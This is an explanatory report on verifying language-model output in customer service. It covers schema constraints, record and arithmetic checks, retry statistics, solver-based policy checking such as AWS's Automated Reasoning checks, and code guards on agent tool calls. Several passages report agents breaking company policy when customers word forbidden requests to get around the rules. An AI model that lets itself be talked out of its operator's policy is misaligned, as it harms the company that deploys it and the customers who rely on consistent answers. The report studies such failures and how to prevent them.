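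In experiments on eleven open-source models, constrained output was at least as accurate as unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same. For example, constraining the final answer raised the accuracy of six small models by about three to six percentage points on a task that required joining the last letters of several names.

Much of the accuracy loss that people had blamed on enforcing a format seems to come from asking for one in the prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it accounted for 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did far worse when the provider also enforced some formats, losing 59 points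 on mathematics in XML, though it lost nothing in JSON.

The results were less favourable in *STAGE* (2026), where constraining a small model raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 92.1% to 95.2%, but the share of correct values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%. A sensible precaution is to let the model work out its answer in ordinary prose before putting it into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

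### Valid output with wrong contents

Even a perfect constraint checks only what the schema describes. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, the share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models. With constraints, every output fitted. This also removed some errors, as when two models that had written a price from a receipt as text gave the right number under the constraint.

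Other errors remained. One task called for a web search and an email. The smallest model only ever did the search, and its output was valid because the schema required at least one action. Another model included the email, but its text read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This was also valid, because the schema only required that the field contain some text.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema". Larger models are prone to it too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a given schema. On ordinary text, 99.9% of GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema, but only 82.5% of the values were right, and fewer than half of the outputs were right in every field. The most accurate model got 83.0% of values right. In a smaller test on meeting transcripts, accuracy changed by between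 −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points when the provider enforced the schema.

The benchmark overstates the errors somewhat. It counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Newer models may also do better. But some of the errors were real and hard to see. In one transcript, a team gave its target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". No rule about the format of an age range would catch that error, so software would have to compare the range with the transcript.

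### Matching figures, names and dates to the record

Record matching compares each checkable value in a draft with the source it should have come from. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a version for insurance claims and invoices, and the same steps work for a customer's booking:

1. Software finds the values in the draft, such as amounts, names, dates and reference numbers.
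2. It converts them to a standard form, so that "$420", "420.00" and "USD 420" all become the same number.
3. It looks for an exact match in the record.
4. If there is none, it may look for a close match, called a fuzzy match.
5. It checks whether the value has the right role, for instance by looking for a label such as "Total:" next to it.

Values are harder to find in free text than in separate fields, and the text may not state a figure at all. If the model fills in fields and also writes the email, the two can disagree. For example, the *refund_amount* field might hold 345 while the email gives the refund as $420. The software therefore has to check the text that the customer will read.

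Fuzzy matching suits names much better than amounts. A common similarity measure counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. "Katherine Hughes" and "Catherine Hughes" differ in one character out of 16, so they are 94% similar and probably refer to the same person. "$1,420.00" and "$1,520.00" are 89% similar but $100 apart. A threshold loose enough for misspelled names would let that error through, so amounts and booking references need exact matches.

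The role of a value matters because a record contains many numbers. A booking made on the 24th for two passengers contains both 24 and 2, so either number in a draft will match something in the record, even if the draft uses it to mean something else. Răduță and colleagues describe a method that scores an amount lower when it appears in the document in the wrong role than when it appears beside its proper label. Their company, FlowX.AI, sells business software. The paper's only case study uses invented figures, so it shows how the method works but not how many errors it catches.

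Matching amounts against the record can fail for refunds. The $420 in the draft is in the record because the customer paid that amount, but the correct refund of $345 isn't, because nobody has calculated it yet. A check that accepts only amounts found in the record would accept the $420 and reject the $345. Comparing roles doesn't solve this. If the software rejected $420 because it is recorded as a fare and not a refund, it would also reject every correct full refund.

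The airline therefore needs an arithmetic check, which tests whether the numbers in a message are consistent. On an invoice, the items should add up to the total, and the due date should come after the invoice date. For a refund, the fare minus the fee should equal the amount refunded. The correct draft passes because $420 − $75 = $345. But the wrong draft also passes if it gives the fee as zero, because $420 − $0 = $420.

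Such checks sometimes need a small tolerance for rounding. Khatchadourian and Franco accepted database results within 5% of a known total, a tolerance they based on accounting practice. This may be reasonable for a bank's quarterly totals, but on a $345 refund it would allow an error of $17.

### Checking wording and cited documents

Software can also search a draft for required or banned words. In one of Khatchadourian and Franco's tasks, a disclaimer had to match the approved text exactly. Requiring certain items is one of the few automatic ways to catch omissions. For example, the airline could require every refund email to state the amount, the fee and the payment date. Such a rule catches only omissions that somebody has anticipated, and a draft can satisfy it with a false statement such as "no fee applies".

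Lists of forbidden words are cruder, because a word can be harmless in one sentence and harmful in another. A filter for "guarantee" blocks both "we guarantee a refund" and "we can't guarantee a refund", but misses "you will definitely get your money back". The clinic in the Hamm case used this kind of filter.

If a draft cites a document, code can check whether the document exists, whether it is the current version, and whether a quoted sentence appears in it. This catches invented references like those in Deloitte's report, but it doesn't show whether a real document supports the claim. Răduță and colleagues cite a Stanford evaluation in which legal research tools invented some citations and misstated court decisions in others. A lookup would catch only the invented citations. The $420 draft would pass because the policy page exists and contains the 24-hour rule.

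### What happens when a draft fails

Software that finds a fault can block the message, have the model try again, send a prewritten message instead, or pass the case to a person.

Blocking alone is safe for the company but leaves the customer without an answer, so it makes sense mainly for messages that nobody is waiting for, such as marketing emails. A prepared text might tell the customer that the airline has received the cancellation and will confirm the refund within two days. That wording is always correct, but somebody still has to answer the customer's question. Passing the case to a person gives the best chance of a right answer but costs the most.

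The company also has to decide what to do when a check can't run, for instance because the booking system is down. If the software sends the draft anyway, the message goes out unchecked at a time when nobody can look up the facts. Treating a check that didn't run as a failed one avoids this but creates more work during an outage.

Retrying takes the least effort and often works for faults of form. If the model left out a bracket or the payment date, a second attempt will probably include it. If the model's output is repeatable at temperature 0, it would write the same faulty draft again, so the software has to raise the temperature or add an instruction. Retrying is riskier for faults of content, because the process stops at the first draft that passes the check, and that draft may still be wrong.

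Suppose 100 customers have cancelled late. On each attempt at a message, the model has a 10% chance of writing the correct amount, a 50% chance of promising a full refund, and a 40% chance of giving an amount that matches neither the record nor the arithmetic. The airline's checks reject only the last kind of message.

| After a rejection | Correct emails sent | Wrong emails sent | Passed to a person |
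|---|---|---|---|
| Pass to a person at once | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Retry once, then pass to a person | 14 | 70 | 16 |
| Retry until a draft passes | 17 | 83 | 0 |

Unlimited retries send 33 more wrong emails than passing each rejected case to a person, and nobody is there to correct the errors. A rejection is a sign that the case is difficult for the model, and retrying ignores that information.

The general formula for the share of accepted drafts that are wrong is

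*e* × *b* / (*e* × *b* + (1 − *e*) × *a*)

where *e* is the share of drafts with an error, *a* is the chance that the check accepts a correct draft and *b* is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the example *e* is 0.9, *a* is 1 and *b* is 5/9, which gives 83%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so further retries can't reduce that share. Only a better model or a better check can. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact law for the errors that an imperfect check accepts, together with the cost of the retries.

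A poorly designed check can make the result even worse. If the airline's software accepted only amounts found in the booking record, it would reject the correct $345 every time, and each series of retries would end with a message promising $420. Telling the model why its draft failed might lead it to promise $420 sooner.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and then used a larger set to see which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the standard tests but were wrong, and some could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, however many attempts they had. When the researchers counted a wrong program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below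 ten, even if extra attempts carried no penalty. For some weak models, the best number was zero when a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

The researchers' explanation also applies to customer messages, although the models in that study are old and emails differ from programs. Cases that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a draft that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

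### Coverage, misses and false alarms

Each of these checks gives the $420 draft a pass:

| Check | What the draft contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every field is present and has the right type | Pass |
| Record matching | $420 is the fare in the booking record | Pass |
| Arithmetic | $420 fare − $0 fee = $420 refund | Pass |
| Compulsory wording | The amount, the fee ("no fee applies") and the payment date | Pass |
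| Cited document | The policy page exists and contains the 24-hour rule | Pass |

All five verdicts are correct, since the draft does have each of these properties, but none of the checks compares 30 hours with 24.

The useful measure here is coverage, the share of important errors that a check can detect. (Geng's team uses the same word for the share of schemas that an engine can handle.) Suppose that of the airline's 200 daily errors, 60 are wrong facts about the booking, 90 are misstated or misapplied policies, and 50 are omissions, unauthorised promises and unsuitable tone. Record matching can detect only the wrong facts, so its coverage is at most 30%.

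Coverage can be quite different when measured by money lost instead of by number of errors. If a policy error costs $75 and every other error costs $20, the 200 errors cost $8,950 a day, and the wrong facts account for $1,200 of that. Record matching then covers 30% of the errors but only 13% of the losses. The share of losses covered shows whether the checks catch the costliest errors, and a company has to work it out from its own mistakes. It can start by running the checks on the wrong messages that auditors find in random samples, though this leaves out errors that the auditors missed.

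A check can miss an error by passing a wrong draft, or raise a false alarm by stopping a correct one. Exact matching tends to cause false alarms. When Chavan compared values character by character, 10 of the 23 apparent errors were only differences of format, such as "TechCorp Inc." with and without the full stop. Ignoring punctuation and capital letters removed these 10.

Even a low rate of false alarms stops many correct drafts, because most drafts are correct. If record matching catches all 60 wrong facts and wrongly stops 1% of the 9,800 correct drafts, it holds back 158 drafts a day, 98 of which are correct. Loosening the rule would stop fewer correct drafts but let more errors through.

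Misses do more harm, partly because nothing draws attention to them. A tired reviewer may miss one wrong refund and catch the next, but checks that pass one full refund after 30 hours will pass every other one until somebody adds a rule that compares the cancellation time with the policy's limit.

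## Checking answers and actions against written policy

A programmer could write that missing rule in a few minutes, because the airline's refund policy is one sentence long. Policy encoding, restating a written policy as rules that a computer can evaluate, takes far more work when the policy runs to hundreds of pages and its exceptions are in other chapters. Companies can avoid this work by putting the policy text in a model's prompt and having the model apply it. According to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), this is the dominant approach when a model judges text against a policy. But once a company has encoded its policy, software can check the promises in a message and also check the model's actions, such as paying a refund, before the model takes them.

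### From a written policy to a verdict

Checking a refund email against the airline's policy takes four steps:

1. *Extract the variables.* The policy depends on the price *p*, the hours *h* between booking and cancellation, and the refund *r*.
2. *Write the rules.* If *h* ≤ 24, then *r* = *p*. If *h* > 24, then *r* = *p* − 75.
3. *Translate the draft into claims about the variables.* "You cancelled your $420 ticket after 30 hours, so we will refund $420" has two premises, *p* = 420 and *h* = 30, and the conclusion *r* = 420.
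4. *Run a logic solver*, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true at once.

The airline does the first two steps once, and its software repeats the other two for every draft.

The solver first tests whether the conclusion is compatible with the rules and premises. With *p* = 420 and *h* = 30, the rules give *r* = 345, so *r* can't also be 420 and the solver reports a contradiction. If the conclusion is compatible, the solver tests its opposite. If the opposite is impossible, the conclusion must follow. If both are possible, the answer is undetermined.

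| Premises | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 420, *h* = 30 | *r* = 345 | Follows from the rules |
| *p* = 420, *h* = 30 | *r* = 420 | Contradicts the rules |
| *p* = 420 | *r* = 420 | Undetermined |
| *p* = 420, *h* = 20 | *r* = 420 | Follows from the rules |

The $420 draft may well leave out when the customer cancelled, which is the case in the third row. The software then has to take *h* from the booking record. Even without the record, the airline can see from the verdict that the promise depends on a fact missing from the draft.

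### Correct proofs from wrong translations

The last row shows what happens when the translation step misreads 30 hours as 20. Suppose the customer lives in Honolulu, which is ten hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The booking record gives the booking time as 18:00 UTC on Monday, and the customer writes that they cancelled at 2 p.m. local time on Tuesday. A model that ignores the time zones counts 20 hours, and the solver approves the false promise. The solver's proof is correct given the claims it received, since anyone who cancels a $420 ticket after 20 hours is due $420, but the claim that the customer cancelled after 20 hours is false.

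Most systems use a language model for the translation because customers and models both write in prose. The model may translate the same draft differently each time, so the check as a whole is not deterministic.

A wrong translation can also produce the right verdict. If the model reads 30 hours as 50, the solver still rejects the $420. An airline that tests only the verdicts won't notice the mistake. The same fault could make the model read another customer's 10 hours as 30 and cost that customer $75.

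In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared 950 model-written logical translations, covering 197 problems, with a reference translation of each problem. In 260 cases the solver gave the same verdict for both although the two weren't logically equivalent. Some of the model-written translations reversed a comparison or left out a requirement. The rate in ordinary use may differ, partly because the researchers excluded translations that the solver couldn't process. A reference can also be incomplete, in which case a better translation counts as wrong.

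The researchers then trained a model to read a problem and its translation and judge whether the two match. Given a right and a wrong translation, it scored the right one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that measured how well five translations agreed with one another. The results aren't independent, because several of the researchers work for Amazon, which sells a product with this weakness, but they don't make the product look good.

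Another way to limit translation errors is to give the model smaller questions. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, check confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. A model answers specific questions about each clause, and ordinary code applies the rules to the answers. The airline could similarly ask "When did the customer cancel?" and have code do the subtraction. An employee can check an answer to that question much more easily than a logical formula. (The airline has both times in its records, of course, so it need not ask a model at all.)

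### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released a product of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, in August 2025 and announced it in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind the product. An, Bayless and colleagues have since revised the paper.

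A company uploads its policy, and the software splits it into passages. A language model translates each passage into variables and rules, and the software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Experts can then read the rules in structured English, see warnings about contradictory rules and unused variables, and run test questions.

Three language models each translate the answer into premises and conclusions. A solver compares the translations and, by default, checks the answer against the policy only if all three are logically equivalent. Otherwise it reports the translation as ambiguous. The main verdicts on the answer are "valid" (it follows from the policy), "invalid" (it contradicts the policy), "satisfiable" (the policy doesn't settle it) and "impossible" (the premises conflict with the policy).

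One of the paper's examples shows how this can improve on a model's judgement. A park charges $50, with reductions for seniors and in the low season, and lets visitors pay part of the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it isn't. Admission costs $35.75 without credits, but a senior who uses $15 worth of credits pays $35.34 in total, despite getting a smaller discount. The solver found both the case where the chatbot's answer is right and the case where it is wrong, and reported the answer as satisfiable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both now more than a year old, accepted the chatbot's answer with plausible but flawed reasoning.

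### What the "99%" measures

AWS's researchers tested the product on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about 59 documents. The answers to these questions are often right only under certain conditions. The researchers made wrong answers by removing those conditions, reversing the conclusion or combining contradictory conditions. The test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the product shouldn't approve. The product checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions in all. Nobody corrected the automatically written rules before the test.

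They define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The product wrongly approved 10 answers, and 1 − 10/1,689 is 99.4%. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers (14.9%) and gave the other 962 different verdicts, such as "satisfiable" or "ambiguous". The same test included language models as judges.

| Method | Soundness | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 |
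|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's product, three translations that agree | 99.4% | 10 | 169 |
| AWS's product, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 317 |
| Model judge, three votes that agree | 98.2% | 30 | 366 |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 | 622 |

With a single translation, the product did about as well as a model judge whose three votes had to agree. Much of the product's extra caution therefore comes from requiring three translations to agree.

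Soundness is a poor guide for a company whose drafts are mostly right. A check that approved nothing would score 100%. If 2% of an airline's drafts are wrong, approving every draft would score 98%. Ten of the 179 approvals were wrong, or about one in 18.

Approvals would be more reliable at the airline because few of its drafts are wrong. If the product kept the same detection rates on 10,000 drafts, it would approve about 1,460 correct ones and four wrong ones, or one wrong approval in roughly 400. But more than 8,500 drafts would still need human review or a rewrite. An airline that reviews every draft would save less than a sixth of its reviewers' time.

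AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In its researchers' test, however, the product detected 15% of the correct responses, and 42% of its verdicts were right overall. The 99% may come from another test, but the launch post doesn't explain how AWS measured it. AWS still used the phrase "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

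The researchers defend the low approval rate because they think a wrong approval in a regulated industry does far more harm than sending a correct answer to a person or back to the model. On policies from six businesses, rewriting answers with the solver's feedback raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Rewriting an answer until it passes can also let wrong answers through, but the feedback didn't seem to cause much of this. On 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, the product approved one answer after up to ten rounds, while a model judge whose three votes had to agree approved nine.

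Correcting the rules by hand helped too. For Ryanair's refund policy, the automatic rules approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After experts spent several hours correcting them, the rules approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. However, the experts had used about two thirds of these test answers while making the corrections. And with only 18 wrong answers tested, the true share of wrong answers that the corrected rules approve could still be around 15%.

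No independent test of the product seems to exist. AWS's researchers haven't published their altered version of ConditionalQA, and they acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble real model mistakes.

An Automated Reasoning check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is long for live chat. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product returns a verdict but doesn't block anything, so the company using it needs its own software to act on the result. A "valid" verdict covers only statements that the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student who submits homework late with a fake doctor's note may pass the check if no variable records whether a note is genuine. An airline email that gives the correct $345 and adds an unauthorised $50 voucher could pass for the same reason.

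### Guards on actions

A model acts for a company by calling tools, which are functions in the company's software such as *cancel_reservation* or *issue_refund*. Engineers call a model with such tools an agent. A guard is code that runs before a tool call and blocks the call if it would break policy.

Suppose the airline's agent calls *issue_refund* with the booking reference and the amount 420. The guard looks up the price and the two times, finds that 30 hours have passed, calculates a refund of $345 and blocks the call. No model has to translate anything, because the amount is already in its own field. The guard's code could handle time zones wrongly, but an engineer who finds that mistake can fix it for every customer at once.

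Guards of this kind don't check what the agent writes to the customer. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into guards, explicitly leaves out rules about what an agent may say. The airline's guard could therefore stop a $420 payment and save the airline $75, even though the agent has already promised the customer $420 by email.

Guards also depend on the records they consult. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes guards whose logic a proof-checking program has verified, but this guarantees only that a guard applies its formal rules correctly to inputs it is set up to trust. If the booking system has the wrong time, a verified guard will pay the wrong refund.

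### How reliably models follow policy unaided

Guards would be unnecessary if agents followed the policy in their prompt every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they do. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct result, so an agent that promised $420 but paid the correct $345 could still pass.

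Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, then

pass^k = *s*^*k*

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at a task has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Researchers score a whole test by averaging pass^k, the chance of succeeding at a task k times in a row, over all the tasks. This separates consistent agents from erratic ones. If two agents both have an average success rate of 50%, one that always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the others has a pass^8 of 50%, while one with a 50% chance at every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%. The measure suits customer service, where many people ask the same question and each needs the right answer.

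In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Average scores have risen a lot since. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first on the shop tasks, with 91.9%. That average would mean a pass^8 of about 51% if all tasks were equally hard, but the true figure is probably higher because failures tend to cluster on the hard tasks.

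A successor, τ²-bench, adds technical support for a phone company, where the customer also has tools and the agent has to guide the customer. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but developers reported all 30 scores on that list themselves. The best score on the airline tasks in AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline* is only 76.5%. Both lists may be missing results for newer models.

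Faults in the tests may explain part of the gap in airline scores. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. A model that follows the policy can fail such a task. Princeton also publishes results for the 26 tasks without known faults.

Longer policies are harder for models. *FraudBench* (2026) describes another successor, τ-Knowledge, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 banking documents. Even strong models have low success rates on it. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists one developer's self-reported score of 38.1% on a banking test called τ³, which is probably the same test. A real bank's rules are more like these documents than like the short policies in the original test.

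Models are also less reliable when customers push for something the policy forbids. *COMPASS* tested seven models on 5,920 questions in eight industries. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of forbidden requests that the researchers had worded to get around the rules. *LLM agents do not reliably follow company policies*, a Notes by Lex commentary on the July 2026 benchmark HANDBOOK.md, points out that ordinary workplace requests can also lead agents to break their guidelines.

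### Turning policy text into guards

Writing guards by hand for every rule is slow, so researchers at IBM had language models write them (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*). In their system, a model first reads the policy and picks out the passages that apply to each tool. For example, the rules for the cancellation tool in τ-bench's airline policy allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, require travel insurance for some later cancellations, and require the customer's explicit confirmation in every case.

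The model also writes examples of requests that obey or break each rule. A code-writing model turns these into tests, then writes the guard and repairs it until the guard passes or the model reaches a limit on attempts. The finished guard is ordinary code that returns an explanation when it refuses a call, so that the agent can change its plan.

Both stages made mistakes. The best model overall, GPT-4o, found 77% of the relevant policy passages, and 12% of the passages it picked were irrelevant. It did worse when the researchers added unrelated policies to the document. A missed passage never becomes a guard, so Zwerdling and colleagues built a screen that shows a human expert which parts of the document are not yet covered. On 61 tests the researchers wrote by hand, the guards passed 82% on average when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. Guards failed more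 often by blocking permitted requests than by allowing forbidden ones, because faulty code kept them from finishing.

The guards still improved the agent's results considerably. Zwerdling and colleagues used the 22 τ-bench airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids.

| Safeguard | Tasks where all ten attempts succeeded | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 5 of 22 | 45% |
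| Best result from policy reminders before each action | 6 of 22 | Slightly higher |
| Automatically written guards | 11 of 22 | 68.5% |

The middle row suggests that giving a model the rules again helps much less than checking its actions with code. But even with guards, the agent failed at least once in half the tasks. Not every failure breaks a policy, and some of the 22 tasks may be among the faulty ones. The experiment also doesn't show how often the guards would obstruct legitimate requests, because it included only forbidden ones.

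A guard that runs only when an agent acts can't catch a failure to act, such as not cancelling a booking that should be cancelled. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this by turning the policy into a chart of required steps and tracking which ones the agent has completed. This raised pass^4 by 20 percentage points on average. *Beyond IVR* (2026) found a similar benefit in 703 simulated customer support conversations. When software controlled how the policy applied at each stage, GPT-4o-mini followed it better than the more capable GPT-4o did with the policy in its prompt.

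Rules about the conversation itself are harder to put into code. To check that a customer has confirmed a cancellation, a guard has to interpret what the customer wrote. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system unrelated to Malik's of the same name, reports that the public code for IBM's guards has no access to the conversation, although the IBM paper lists the chat history as an input. It also criticises a rival system that looks for keywords, since that system could miss a customer who writes "go ahead" instead of "yes". PolicyGuard uses a language model to read the conversation, so it can recognise the paraphrase but can also misjudge it.

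### Policies that resist encoding

One objection to encoding policies as logical rules is that people wrote the policies for other people to interpret. For example, the Ryanair document offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. Anyone encoding that policy as a logical rule has to decide whether they do.

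Employees have to interpret that sentence too, and without guidance two of them may treat identical customers differently. Encoding the policy forces the company to choose one reading, but if a language model writes the rules, it may make that choice without anyone noticing. The AWS researchers concluded that experts should settle such ambiguities. Those experts should have authority over the policy, because a programmer who decides the question is in effect setting the company's refund terms.

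Contradictions in a written policy can cause more trouble for a solver than for a human reader. The Ryanair policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. A human reader takes the second statement as an exception to the first, but the automatic translation turned them into two rules that can't both hold for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a naive solver could prove that this passenger is due a refund of any size. To avoid this, AWS's product checks for such conflicts before it approves an answer, and reports the case as "impossible". An expert can then add the exception to the first rule.

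Long policies are hard to check for such faults. When AWS's researchers encoded a 274-page document, they got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. An expert spending two minutes on each rule would need about 49 hours to read them all, and would be about as likely to lose concentration as someone reviewing emails. Better displays might help. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to rules about who may use a cloud system. A tool that described in plain language what the rules permitted raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%.

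Companies also have to update their rules when policies change, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) lists expert maintenance among the common limitations of rule-based systems. If the airline raises its fee to $90 on its website but not in its rules, the software will reject every email that states the new fee. The airline may also have to keep the old rule for customers who booked before the change. But one correction to a rule applies to every later message, whereas a company has to tell each employee about a change and hope they remember it. The company can also rerun its saved tests after every change. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced tools to reduce the manual work of improving a policy's rules, and noted that the quality of the results depends on how well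 a company defines its policy.

Discretion is the hardest part of a policy to encode. Suppose the airline lets its staff waive the $75 fee "in exceptional circumstances", such as a death in the family. A list of accepted circumstances will leave out some that a sensible employee would accept. *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (HKU SPACE, 2025), originally an AWS post, describes automated reasoning as unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement.

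The airline can still encode the limits of that discretion. A rule could allow only a supervisor to waive the fee, cap the waiver at $75, and require the agent to pass any waiver request to a supervisor. The guard would then stop the model from granting a waiver by itself, and the supervisor would decide whether the circumstances are exceptional. This works if the model recognises a request for a waiver, but a grieving customer may not ask for one directly.

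Encoding a policy can also improve it. Under the airline's rules, a customer who cancels a $60 ticket after 30 hours is due $60 − $75 = −$15, so the customer would owe the airline $15. The written policy has the same gap, but employees may never have noticed it because they would have paid the customer nothing. An engineer can find such cases by having the solver look for any values of *p* and *h* that make *r* negative. The airline then has to decide what the customer gets and also add the answer to the written policy.

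## Letting code decide and the model write

A solver or a guard checks a decision that the model has already made. The airline can instead have code make the decision. The code reads the fare and both times from the booking record, applies the policy and gets $345. The model never proposes an amount, so there is no wrong amount to catch or draft to retry.

Letting code decide makes its mistakes harder to notice than using it to check. When code checks a model's answer, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, so people soon notice an out-of-date fee in the code. If the code sets the refund by itself and still uses the $75 fee after the airline has raised it to $90, it will pay every late customer $15 too much, and nothing will draw attention to the mistake.

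### Three ways to divide the work

| Division of labour | The model's part | The code's part | What the model can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret and run | Turns the customer's message into a request that the software recognises | Runs a fixed procedure for that request | It starts the wrong procedure or gives it a wrong detail |
| Compute and phrase | Writes the message around a result | Works out the result and inserts it | It adds a sentence that contradicts the result |
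| Choose a text | Picks one of the replies the company has approved | Sends that reply unchanged | It picks a reply that doesn't fit the customer |

Suppose a customer emails an airline, "My Friday flight is off, what do I get back?" The model has to work out which booking the customer means. If the customer also cancelled a $260 ticket late and the model picks that one, the code correctly calculates a refund of $185, but for a ticket the customer wasn't asking about. The airline can avoid this by showing customers their bookings and having them click on one.

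To phrase the result, the model writes "We will refund" followed by a placeholder, and software replaces the placeholder with $345. The model can't get the figure wrong because it never writes it. But it might add, "Since you cancelled in time, no fee applies", and that false statement would give the customer a reason to dispute a correct amount. The airline could use fixed wording for the whole refund paragraph and have the model write only the greeting and an expression of sympathy. This makes a contradiction less likely, but the model could still make a promise while expressing sympathy.

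The model may also miss that the airline cancelled the flight. Suppose the airline gives a full refund of $420 in that case. If the model starts the procedure for customers who cancel, the code returns only $345. Code can prevent this mistake when the record shows who cancelled. But a customer who hears about the cancellation on the news might press "cancel" in the app before the airline updates its system. The record then shows that the customer cancelled, and the only sign of what happened is in the customer's message, which the code can't interpret.

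Having the model choose among approved texts gives the company the most control over wording. A model limited to such texts couldn't have invented Cursor's one-device rule, because nobody would have approved a text that contained it. But the model can still choose the wrong text, as with the templates that a manager approves. If no approved text answers a customer's question, the model may choose the closest one, which can be true without helping the customer.

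### A dialogue system that runs on commands

Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots, has published a design in which a model interprets messages and code runs the procedures. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) presents the design as a remedy for the faults of older chatbots, including Rasa's own. These sort each message into one of a fixed list of "intents", such as *block_card* or *replace_card*, but a customer who writes "I lost my wallet" may need either or both. They also ignore the rest of the conversation when sorting a message, and developers struggle to keep the intents distinct once there are several hundred.

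The newer design, called CALM, handles a message in three main steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into commands. "I want to transfer $55 to John" becomes three commands, which start the transfer procedure, set the recipient to John and set the amount to 55.
2. Code checks the commands and updates its record of the conversation.
3. Code runs the procedure that a developer has written, asks for any missing details in prepared wording, and pauses when it needs an answer.

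The model can use only seven commands, including ones to start or cancel a procedure, fill in a detail, ask for clarification and pass the customer to a person. None of them can remove a step, so a customer can't talk the model into deleting the balance check from a transfer, although the model can still misread the amount.

Bocklisch and colleagues at Rasa built a banking assistant in both designs and ran 71 test conversations on each. CALM, using GPT-4, passed 95.8% of them and the older design 47.9%. The researchers wrote the tests themselves and used them as a guide while building both assistants. The tests also varied what customers did more than how they phrased it. The comparison was with an older chatbot, so it doesn't show whether code runs a procedure better than a language model that has the same procedure in its prompt.

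CALM also has an optional feature that lets a model rephrase the prepared replies. In one example, "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" becomes a more helpful sentence explaining that the assistant can't add users to a card. But Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning. If a company turns the feature on for refund emails, it once again has to check what the model writes.

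### Amazon Pharmacy's medication directions

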